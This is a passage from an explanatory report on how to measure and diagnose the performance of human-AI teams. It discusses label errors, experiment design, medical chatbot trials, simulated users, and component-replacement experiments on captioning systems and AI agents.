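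Using a single difficulty score also assumes that everyone finds the same cases hard. Suppose people spot 90% of faint fractures and 50% of rare diseases, while an AI spots 50% of the fractures and 90% of the diseases. Averaging the people's and the AI's results gives 70% for both kinds of case, so they look equally difficult. The average hides the difference between people and the AI, which a hospital needs to know to decide which cases should go to the AI.

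Gor and colleagues consider a single scale too limiting for comparing people with AI systems. They analysed over 300,000 answers from 155 people and about 70 AI systems to thousands of quiz questions, and found distinct patterns of strength across fields of knowledge and kinds of reasoning. People may not expect such differences, since Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) report in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that people expect an AI to do better on average than other humans and to vary less between types of problem. Someone who believes this has little reason to check the AI more carefully on the problems where it performs worst.

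A question's difficulty for the pair can also differ from its difficulty for the person or the AI alone. *ChatBench*, a dataset of 396 questions answered by people alone, by AI alone and by people with AI, shows that the AI's accuracy when answering alone fails to predict the accuracy of people using it. A problem may be easy for the AI but hard for a person to describe to it. Researchers therefore need to say whether a "hard" case is hard for people, for the AI or for the two together.

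Difficulty estimates also need more caution for AI systems than for people. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) warns that results from AI benchmarks often do not meet the conditions of human testing. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes language models that changed their answers to personality questionnaires substantially when researchers reversed the order of the questions. If a model's answers depend on such details, a question's estimated difficulty for that model may partly reflect how the question was presented.

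### Wrong labels

A team's score also depends on the label, the answer the researcher records as correct. Suppose 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong at random. A perfect team would score 95%, a team that is actually right 90% of the time would score 86%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 77%. The random errors lower all three scores and slightly shrink the differences between them, but keep the teams in the same order.

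Systematic errors in the labels can change the ranking, for example if the specialists who supply the labels miss the tumours that the radiologist misses but not those that the AI misses. Adding more cases would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Checking the labels against something independent of human readers, such as later biopsy results, can reveal the errors.

### Labels that depend on the decision

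Sometimes the decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. If a judge demands bail from a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have behaved well if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Hospitals face it too, because they take biopsies mainly from the patients they call back.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how a randomised experiment can measure whether advice helps despite this. Chance decides in which cases the judge sees the AI's recommendation, and the people under arrest do not know whether the judge saw one. The two groups of cases should then contain the same share of people who would behave well if released without bail. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group:

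| | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail | 700 | 720 |
| Released and committed a new crime | 140 | 145 |
| Released and behaved well | 560 | 575 |
| Had to pay bail | 300 | 280 |
| Had to pay bail but would have behaved well | unknown (x) | x − 15 |
| Total errors | 140 + x | 130 + x |

Apart from random variation, both groups contain the same number of people who would behave well. If the judge releases 15 more of them with the AI's help, the judge demands bail unnecessarily from 15 fewer. New crimes rise by five, so total errors fall by ten. This holds whatever x is, even though the number of errors in each group is unknown. Without AI, it could be anything from 155 to 435.

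A simpler score, the share of released people who committed a new crime, would miss the improvement. That share is 20.0% without the AI and 20.1% with it, which makes the AI look slightly harmful. However, the AI is beneficial here only if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least a third as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The "AI" was a simple risk score, based on age and criminal history, that led to a bail recommendation. The judge agreed with the recommendations 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see them, but the judge's error rate did not change significantly.

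The researchers also estimated how the score would perform without a judge, although it never decided a real case alone. They knew what it recommended for everyone, but not how people it would have released but the judge required to post bail would have behaved if released. They therefore calculated the best and worst possible results. Even under the most favourable assumptions, the score alone would demand bail unnecessarily much more often than the judge. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

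These are interim results, and the method has limits. It counts bail as the right decision for anyone who would commit a crime if released without it, even if that person would commit the crime anyway. It also assumes that recommendations in earlier cases do not affect how the judge decides later ones without them. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible, but a judge who learned from the score would still make the difference between the groups less clear. The design's great advantage is that researchers can use it where the law does not let a machine decide, because the judge makes every decision.

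### Instructions that do not define the task

Participants in an experiment can also do badly because they cannot work out what a good decision would be. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) proposes testing whether a perfectly rational person could find the best decision from the information the researchers provided. That person would need to know the possible outcomes, the available choices and how the researchers score each combination. They would also need enough information to work out how likely each outcome is.

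Hullman and colleagues would score each choice by what the person could expect from that information, and not by how it turned out.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which 500 people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be late, and participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how many flights are late. The researchers find that people who see explanations follow more wrong advice, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

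Participants are not told how often flights are late, and that number can decide what they should do. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time for both late and punctual flights. If half of all flights are late, a warning from the AI means an 80% chance of delay, and people should not book. If only one flight in ten is late, the same warning means a 31% chance, and they should ignore it. Participants who guess differently about how common delays are will respond differently to the same advice, and the researchers will mistake some of those guesses for bias. The imaginary researchers show a confidence figure for each prediction but never explain exactly which probability it represents.

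Once the task is clear, Hullman and colleagues can divide a participant's loss into four parts. Participants may start with the wrong idea of how common each outcome is, fail to take in what the screen shows, combine the two badly, or choose the wrong action for what they now believe. Misunderstanding the instructions can contribute to all four. Measuring the parts separately requires extra questions, such as asking for the probability of a delay before the decision.

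Few studies meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Four did not report enough detail to tell, and the other 25 did not give enough information. Among studies that seemed to give enough, the most common mistake was to tell participants the AI's accuracy in earlier tests, then show them cases on which its accuracy was different.

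Hullman and colleagues defend precise experiments against the objection that they may be less realistic because people in real jobs never receive such complete instructions. They reply that people at work have their own goals and knowledge, which they may not bring to an artificial task. If researchers leave gaps for participants to fill, they also test whether participants happen to share their assumptions. Where people's own knowledge matters, researchers can include it through initial judgements, as the rational benchmark does.

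Some results hold even when the task is vague. If participants are randomly assigned to receive AI advice and accuracy is higher with it, the advice improved accuracy under those conditions. But the researchers cannot conclude that people without the advice decided badly, or that people with it relied on it too much.

Scoring causes a similar problem. In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers judged decisions by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay, and often everyone earned the same whatever they answered. A hospital can make the same mistake if it tells radiologists to miss as few cancers as possible and then judges them by overall accuracy. The extra false alarms will look like poor judgement, even though the radiologists are doing what the hospital asked.

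## Tracing failures through a conversation with an AI

Software that reads mammograms receives the image directly, but a chatbot receives only what the user types, so its advice may be wrong because a patient forgot to mention a symptom. A conversation also leaves a written record, which researchers can search to find where the failure occurred.

### A trial of medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. In 2024 the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each worked through up to two of ten scenarios as if they were the patient. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants were randomly assigned to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control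 group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

Participants first chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the best choice, and only that choice counted as correct.

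Participants then listed all the medical conditions that had influenced their decision. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had each listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers merged these lists. An answer was correct if it included at least one condition from the merged list, whatever else it included.

Chatbot users chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, at around 43%. They were worse at naming a relevant condition. Whichever model they used, fewer than 34.5% did so, and the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

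This comparison does not measure augmentation, because the control group had help too. The chatbots may have improved on people's unaided judgement and still been less useful than a good website.

### Where the relevant conditions disappeared

Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

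| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The share fell by 18 to 32 points between the first two stages, and by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the final answer. A better medical model could do little to reduce either loss, because all three models already did well when given the full scenario.

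The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so users could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. Some of the conditions they listed may have come from their own knowledge.

The researchers traced only the conditions in this way, although the course of action matters more to a patient, who can rightly go to hospital without knowing what is wrong. The models may be responsible for much more of the failure to choose the right course of action, since they chose it in only 56.3% of cases on average when they had the full scenario.

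### Omissions and misreadings

The first loss may occur because users leave out symptoms or because models misread what users type. It may also come from a difference in the questions. When researchers gave each model the full scenario, they asked directly for relevant conditions, but a user might ask only whether to see a doctor. A sensible reply to that user could name no condition and so count as a loss.

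The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In a conversation about gallstones, the user never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Because the sample is small, the 95% exact confidence interval for the share of incomplete first messages is wide, from about 34% to 72%.

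The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. Two others focused too much on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another conversation, the model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

It is not always clear whether the user or the model made the mistake. Two users gave GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second user said that the headache had come on suddenly, an important warning sign. The first user left this out, and the model did not ask about it. Responsibility depends on whose job it is to obtain the information.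 In a clinic it is the doctor's job because, as Bean and colleagues note, patients may not know which symptoms matter.

### Why the percentages cannot be divided

Dividing 34.5 by 65.7 gives the rate at which GPT-4o's users adopted a relevant suggestion, about half the time, only if no user named a relevant condition that GPT-4o had not mentioned.

Suppose GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 394 of 600 conversations, and 207 final answers contained one. If all 207 answers came from those 394 conversations, 53% of the users who were told a relevant condition would have included one in their answer. But if 57 came from the other 206 conversations, where users relied on their own knowledge, the figure would be only 150 of 394, or 38%. The percentages in the table fit both possibilities. Bean and colleagues have published the conversations and answers, so other researchers can count directly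 how often a relevant condition appeared in both.

Even this count would not give the relative AI reliance (RAIR), because the participants gave no initial judgement. Some may have suspected the right condition before they opened the chat.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether the models' scores on medical exam questions could have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a collection drawn from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people using them did on the matching scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, since only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage. But exam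 questions also supply all the information needed for an answer, so they can't be used to find out what a user would leave out.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with simulated users, which developers also use to test AI agents. In 300 conversations, GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted one of the three models. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than real people. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

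The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, real people typically did only two or three points better at choosing a course of action. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions had no visible relationship. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship, but the simulations clearly made the chatbots look more helpful than they were.

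Other research suggests why. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) found that language models playing patients tend to be too polite, structured and medically coherent. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared such models with people trained to play patients with respiratory problems. The models reproduced the clinical content fairly well but differed in conversational style and emotional expression. A simulated patient who describes every symptom clearly doesn't test how the chatbot handles the incomplete descriptions that many of Bean and colleagues' participants gave.

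### Evidence from newer models

The trial used three models from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of how models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic responded to vague complaints. In one script, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection. Together, these facts suggest a life-threatening complication.

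Across four scripts and three models, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three replies to the vomiting message asked about chronic illness or regular medication. The researchers then added an instruction to ask the most important questions first. With that instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave premature advice, but only one of the three models asked about illness or medication in its first reply to the vomiting message.

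Because a fixed script reveals the crucial facts whether or not the model asks for them, Hua and colleagues ran 12 more conversations in which a simulated patient disclosed facts only when asked. Neither design involved human users, and the researchers ran each combination only once. The study shows that current models can still fail to ask for crucial information, but it does not measure how often patients would be harmed.

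Some errors occur even when nobody has to get the facts from a patient. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used prepared cases to test a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases suitable for home treatment. Hua and colleagues add that its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. A patient who repeats such reassurance can therefore get worse advice even after reporting every symptom.

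People with medical training may get much more from these tools. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Students may know better which symptoms to report and which suggestions to reject. But their cases and task differed from those in Bean and colleagues' trial, so training may not be the only explanation.

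A larger trial in China could show more about how chatbots change people's minds. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) describes a plan for 6,360 people to judge a medical case, consult either a DeepSeek model or a search engine, and judge it again. This design records the initial judgements that Bean and colleagues lacked. The researchers completed the trial in July 2025, but the entry gives no results.

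One of its rules could favour the chatbot. The researchers exclude anyone who finishes in under three minutes with a search engine or under six minutes with a chatbot. The higher minimum time may remove more careless participants from the chatbot group.

### Conversations about exam questions

*ChatBench* applied a similar analysis outside medicine. Its questions came from MMLU, a widely used AI benchmark, and covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants chatted with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

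The gap in accuracy between the AI alone and people using it depended on how the researchers tested the AI. When they allowed it to reply only with the letter of an answer, as many benchmarks do, the gap averaged 21 percentage points. When they let it write freely, as it would in a chat, the gap fell to 10 points. A crude test of the AI alone can therefore exaggerate how much the conversation changes the result.

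Only 34% of conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the user entering the question almost word for word, the AI answering it and the user submitting that answer. To see what happened in the others, the researchers took questions that the AI alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts and examined the conversations in which users still gave a wrong final answer.

| What the AI gave the user | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
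|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

Most of these failures happened before the user had a correct answer to accept or reject. Teaching users to trust the AI more would have prevented at most 36% of the failures with GPT-4o and 23% with Llama. This analysis avoids the problem with the medical percentages because it links what the AI wrote in each conversation to that user's final answer.

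The users' wording probably contributed to the failures. In 69% of the failures with GPT-4o and 58% of those with Llama, the first substantive message did not closely copy the question, and users often left out essential information. Measuring how much this mattered would also require knowing how often successful conversations began the same way.

Conversations could also improve the result. Some users correctly answered questions that the AI alone got right in fewer than 10% of attempts. In nearly half of these conversations, the AI produced the right answer, which suggests that the user's prompts helped it.

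The researchers also built a simulated user, which at first greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training it on real conversations raised the correlation between its accuracy and real users' accuracy on new questions from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. Testing the AI alone with free-text answers gave correlations of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama, so for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than this simpler test.

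### How researchers code conversations

To produce such figures, researchers have to code the conversations, that is, assign each message or answer to a category. Bean and colleagues used software to decide whether a participant had named a relevant condition. It accepted spellings that differed from the doctors' list by up to 20% of the characters. In 200 answers also scored by hand, 95.8% of the matches it accepted were correct, and it found 95.8% of the answers it should have accepted. The researchers had chosen the 20% limit using the same 200 answers, so the software may do slightly worse on others. Participants who described a condition in everyday words could lose credit for a correct idea, though judging by the hand-scored answers, this was rare.

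The researchers used GPT-4o, which was also one of the models in the trial, to list the conditions in the models' messages. *ChatBench* also used GPT-4o to code its conversations, and told it both the correct answer and the user's choice. Hindsight may therefore have influenced how GPT-4o classified ambiguous replies, as in the reviews of interval cancers. Human coders who do not know the outcome could check a sample.

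In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 12 long conversations from the medical trial without knowing which model had taken part or whether the user had chosen correctly. They used four scales from an assessment of medical school applicants, including one for how well the model structured the conversation. Their agreement averaged 0.75 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank everything in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Agreement was perfect on one scale but only 0.58 on the hostility scale.

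In one case, the two experts disagreed about why a model had failed to reply. One saw a technical fault, which counts here as a failure of the environment, and the other saw hostile behaviour, which counts as a failure of the AI. The experts discussed their differences and agreed on more detailed criteria.

Amelung and colleagues found that the models rarely asked targeted questions, so the users were probably not entirely to blame for their incomplete descriptions. But they had deliberately selected some of the longest conversations, and 12 out of 1,800 are too few to show how common the problem was. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations themselves, but their article gives no measure of agreement between readers.

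### What people do not type

A transcript doesn't show which parts of the AI's replies the user read. When Hua and colleagues typed the vomiting message into ChatGPT, they received a long reply about food poisoning, with a question about major medical conditions only at the end. A coder would record that the reply included the question, but a patient who felt very ill might have stopped reading before reaching it.

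Users' reasons also aren't always visible in the conversation. One of Bean and colleagues' participants seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later, which a coder could easily mistake for forgetfulness. Two others appear to have treated the model like a person, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The researchers learned this only because they had asked participants to explain their decisions.

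Collecting more conversations does not solve the problem. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) assembled 11,000 real conversations about health, with categories that clinicians helped to define. The users asked their own questions rather than following a researcher's scenario, but a chat log alone usually doesn't show the correct diagnosis or what the person did next.

*More than Decision Support* (2026) used a diary to collect some of the missing information. Patients submitted their conversations and recorded why they had consulted the AI, how it had influenced them and what they had discussed with a doctor. Such accounts depend on people's memory and on how well they understand their own decisions.

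Asking users for an initial judgement would show who already had the right answer, but it may change how they use the AI. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o users were 9 points more accurate than Llama users when they went straight to the chat, but only 5 points more accurate when they first answered the question themselves.

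## Replacing one part of the team at a time

An error that appears at one stage can have its cause at another. When a radiologist accepts wrong advice from software, the mistake appears when the radiologist weighs the advice, but the cause may be a blurred image or software trained on too few scans of that kind. The radiologist may also have stopped checking the software because it was right so often the previous month. Similarly, researchers can see from a transcript that a chatbot never gave a clear answer, but not whether a fuller question or a better model would have produced one.

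Component replacement tests which parts of a team or its environment affect the joint score. Researchers change one part, hold the rest fixed and measure how much the score changes.

| Replacement | What a large rise in the joint score suggests |
|---|---|
| Give the AI complete and accurate inputs | The AI can do its part but was not getting what it needed |
| Replace the AI's advice with correct answers | People would use better advice if they had it |
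| Remove the user and let the AI do the whole task | The team loses something in the exchange between user and AI, or in the user's own work |
| Supply missing information, such as the patient's history | The environment was holding back a team that could have used the information |

Some experiments make two of these changes at once. Bean and colleagues, for example, removed the user and also made the input complete by giving chatbots the full medical scenarios.

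Teams A and B, two of the invented teams that scored 76%, would score differently if the AI's advice were always right. Team A's members are right 75% of the time alone and adopt 80% of the correct advice that contradicts them, so the team would score 75 + 25 × 0.80 = 95%. For Team B, the two figures are 65% and 40%, so it would score only 65 + 35 × 0.40 = 79%. A better AI could therefore raise Team A's score by up to 19 points, but Team B would gain at most three until its members changed how they respond to advice.

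This calculation assumes that people keep adopting correct advice at the old rate. If they followed it more readily, the result would reflect both better advice and greater trust.

A small rise is harder to interpret than a large one, because the replaced part may have been good already or another part may be limiting the team's score.

### What has to stay the same

The comparison isolates one part only if the researchers keep everything else as it was:

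- **Cases.** Each condition needs cases of the same difficulty, which random assignment provides on average.
- **People.** Chance should decide who works in which condition. If the same people work in several, they need time to forget the cases.
- **Beliefs about the AI.** People should have heard the same things about it and seen it succeed and fail equally often beforehand.
- **Interface.** Correct answers should appear in the same place, style and length as ordinary advice, and after the same delay.
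- **Other software.** The AI's instructions, tools and memory should not change along with the model.
- **Time, pay and scoring.** A more generous time limit can look like a better AI.

The software that runs a model can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that control simulated robots. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of 456 tests when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own program for coding agents, and 22% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. Some of the gap may come from the adapter that connected the model to Claude Code. A developer who switched the model and the program together could easily attribute the whole change in score to the model.

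People's beliefs about an AI are the hardest to hold fixed, because people keep learning about it as they use it. Measuring the joint score right after the change and again after some practice separates the effect of the new part from the effect of getting used to it.

### Repairing a captioning system

In 2011, Parikh and Zitnick replaced parts of computer-vision systems with people to find the weakest part. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues turned the idea into a method for deciding what to improve. Their system captioned photographs and had no human user, but its parts depended on one another much as team members do.

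The system captioned images in three steps. A visual detector listed words for what it found in the image. A language model, which did not have access to the image, turned the words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then compared the captions with the image and picked one.

The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one part, fed the corrected output back into the system and let the remaining parts run as usual. Workers added or removed objects and activities in the detector's output. They rejected captions from the language model that were badly worded or described something implausible, and they chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The joint score came from other workers' ratings of the final captions for 1,000 images.

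| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but repairing the reranker helped more. Counting visible errors can mislead, as with the language model. Workers rejected a quarter of the system's top captions for their wording or plausibility, but removing such captions gained only 1.5 points because most of them had other faults too.

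Repairs sometimes made a caption worse. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the language model wrote about a person instead of a teddy bear, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting only the detector's list of activities left the overall score at 57.1%, no better than before, partly because the language model could not build sensible sentences from the corrected verbs. Nushi and colleagues therefore advised against improving the detector without also improving the language model.

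Across all the images, though, these interactions nearly cancelled out. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything at once. A designer who looked only at the totals would miss the interactions in individual photographs, such as the one of the teddy bear.

The gains are also larger than engineers should expect from real improvements, because the workers supplied nearly perfect parts that may be impossible to build. The repaired reranker had a further advantage because people chose its captions and people rated them. Nushi and colleagues suggest also testing imperfect repairs by applying only some of the corrections. The full set of repairs cost $1,850, much less than developing three better components to find out which was worth having.

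### Better AI, worse team

Replacing an AI with a more accurate one can lower the joint score if people had learned when to trust the old one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They showed experimentally that people's understanding of this boundary, and the team's performance, depend on how simple the boundary is, how consistently the AI errs and how many features the task has. For example, a radiologist can easily remember that an AI always fails on scans taken after surgery. It is harder to learn when an AI will fail if the rule has five conditions, or if it fails on only some of those scans for no visible reason.

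*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by many of the same researchers, showed that an update that makes the AI more accurate can make the team less accurate. This happens when the updated AI makes new errors in cases where people had learned to trust it.

Suppose a radiologist who is right 70% of the time reads 80 ordinary scans and 20 post-surgery scans. The radiologist has learned to follow the old AI on ordinary scans and ignore it on post-surgery scans.

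| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on ordinary scans | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| AI right on scans after surgery | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| AI alone | 80% | 90% |
| Team with the radiologist's old habits | 94% | 86% |
| Team with the best habits for each AI | 94% | 90% |

The update raises the AI's score by ten points but lowers the team's by eight, because the old AI, though less accurate, failed exactly where the radiologist could take over. The team can recover four of those eight points with practice, if the radiologist learns to follow the new AI on all scans. To recover the other four, the radiologist would have to find some way to recognise the new errors on ordinary scans.

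A developer who tested only the AI would release this update. The 2019 paper proposed training the new version to avoid errors on cases that the old one got right, even if that made it somewhat less accurate overall.

### Removing the user

Researchers often test agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, with and without a partner. τ²-bench, which Barres and colleagues introduced in 2025, simulates customer service. In its telecommunications tasks, the customer has to do part of the work, such as changing a phone setting. In the no-user condition, the agent controls the customer's tools as well as its own. Agents did considerably worse when a simulated customer controlled those tools, so guiding someone else through the repair accounted for much of the difficulty.

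The drop does not show whether the agent explained a step badly or the customer failed to follow a clear instruction. A language model plays the customer, so the agent's score may also fall because of mistakes that no real customer would make. Barres and colleagues limited such mistakes by tying the simulated customer's actions to the state of the phone. They found that simulated customers made fewer errors in these tasks than in the benchmark's retail and airline tasks, where the customer's behaviour is less constrained.

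In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) varied both who was on the team and how its members worked together. The teams answered 38 questions about archaeological data, such as in which century copper had its first peak. An AI agent worked alone or with one or two simulated people, one told to focus on data analysis and the other on interpreting the question. Each set-up ran three times on every question.

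The researchers tried two aids. One was a shared record, written before the work began, of who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed. The other was approval gates, where a named member had to approve certain actions before they took effect. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Team | Score |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.71 |
| AI and two simulated people, no aids | 0.63 |
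| The same, shared record only | 0.69 |
| The same, approval gates only | 0.64 |
| The same, both aids | 0.76 |

Removing both simulated people from the team without aids raises the score from 0.63 to 0.71. Kotalwar and colleagues attribute the team's lower score to poor coordination. In the conversations they examined, a collaborator would raise a sensible doubt and the agent would submit its answer without acting on it. Every score in the table has a standard error of 0.05 or 0.06, so the smaller differences, including the best team's lead over the AI alone, could easily be due to chance.

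In the table, the aids appear to work better together, adding 0.06 and 0.01 separately but 0.13 jointly. But the rows differ in more than the aids. In the gates-only version, the researchers decided who approved which kind of action, whereas in the version with both aids, the team decided this while writing the record. The record also brought more discussion, with 18 messages per session in the full version against 6 without aids. Some of the gain may come from the team choosing its approvers or from talking more. Kotalwar and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are diagnostic and do not cleanly isolate each aid. A version in which the team writes the shared record but the researchers choose the approvers would help separate these effects.

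The effect of the aids also depends on the team's makeup. With only the data analyst present, the team scored 0.73 with the record alone, 0.74 with the gates alone and 0.72 with both, so combining them did not help. With only the interpreter present, it scored 0.64 with the record alone, lower than its 0.68 with no aids.

No real people took part. The same language model played the AI agent and its colleagues, and only their private instructions differed. Human experts could bring knowledge that the model lacks, so removing them might hurt a real team's performance much more.

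### Supplying information and second chances

*Embodied First Exam* also tests robots without a human partner, but it is a good example of replacing parts of the environment. Its agents do tasks such as putting a tomato in a fridge. In the standard setting, an agent sees only the robot's sensor data and usually cannot start again after a mistake. In the privileged setting, it has full access to the simulator, including the exact position of every object, and can restart any number of times. On 391 tasks with both versions, GPT-6 Astra solved 30% in the standard setting and 77% in the privileged one.

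That comparison shows that the conditions matter a great deal. To find out which ones, Wang and colleagues added two of the privileges to the standard interface, separately and together. The baseline is slightly lower in this experiment because some tasks ran in real time, without pausing while the agent reasoned.

| Conditions for GPT-6 Astra | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 28% |
| With exact object information | 45% |
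| With unlimited restarts and saved states | 53% |
| With both | 68% |
| Privileged setting | 77% |

The object information adds 17 points to the baseline, or 15 if the agent can already restart. Restarts add 25 points, or 23 if the agent already has the information. The two changes hardly interact overall, so the order in which they are added makes little difference. Other privileges, such as advancing the simulation one step at a time, may account for the remaining nine points.

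The overall figures do not show how exact object information and restarts interact at stages that need precision, such as fitting a part or catching a ball. GPT-6 Astra had failed 91 baseline tests at such a stage. With exact object information, it solved 21% of these tests on a new attempt. It solved 19% in a run where the only change was that the researchers no longer told it when it had succeeded, which approximates the effect of trying again and getting luckier. Restarts raised the figure to 36%, and restarts with object information raised it to 47%. Exact information was therefore of little use at these stages until the agent could also practise.

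Without the rerun, a reader might have attributed all 21% to the object information. Any study that replaces a part only in failed cases needs such a rerun, because some failures will turn into successes by chance.

### Why stage failure rates are not causes

Wang and colleagues also had AI systems divide each task into stages and label where every failed attempt went wrong. Of the attempts that reached a stage involving a material, such as wiping, 66% failed there, compared with 20% for stages involving a mechanism, such as a door. The researchers give three reasons not to conclude that working with materials causes the extra failures.

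Each kind of stage occurs mostly in particular sets of tasks and with particular robots, so the robot or the task may explain differences in their failure rates. Some stages also include more actions than others. Placing an object usually includes grasping and carrying it, while closing a door is a single action. Finally, the categories record what a stage changes in the world but not how much physical contact it needs. Stages that involve pressing or wiping fail 8% of the time on mechanisms such as buttons and 69% of the time on materials.

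A stage's failure rate also covers only the attempts that reached it, and a change in conditions can alter which attempts do. When agents moved from the privileged to the standard setting, the failure rate rose more at precise stages than at coarse ones. The gap between the two increases was 19 points when the researchers compared attempts within sets of tasks, but 10 points when they compared the same agent at the same stage of the same task. About half of the apparent difference therefore came from comparing different attempts.

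The same caution applies if a hospital finds that most errors occur when radiologists accept advice. Easy cases may never lead to a disagreement, so the errors at this stage may reflect the difficulty of the remaining cases.

### Dividing the credit

When two changes interact, the effect of each depends on whether the other has been made. Suppose a team scores 60 points. A better AI alone lowers the score to 58, because users do not recognise its new kinds of error. User training alone raises the score to 64, and both changes together raise it to 80.

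| Order | Contribution of the better AI | Contribution of training |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then training | 58 − 60 = −2 | 80 − 58 = 22 |
| Training first, then AI | 80 − 64 = 16 | 64 − 60 = 4 |
| Average | 7 | 13 |

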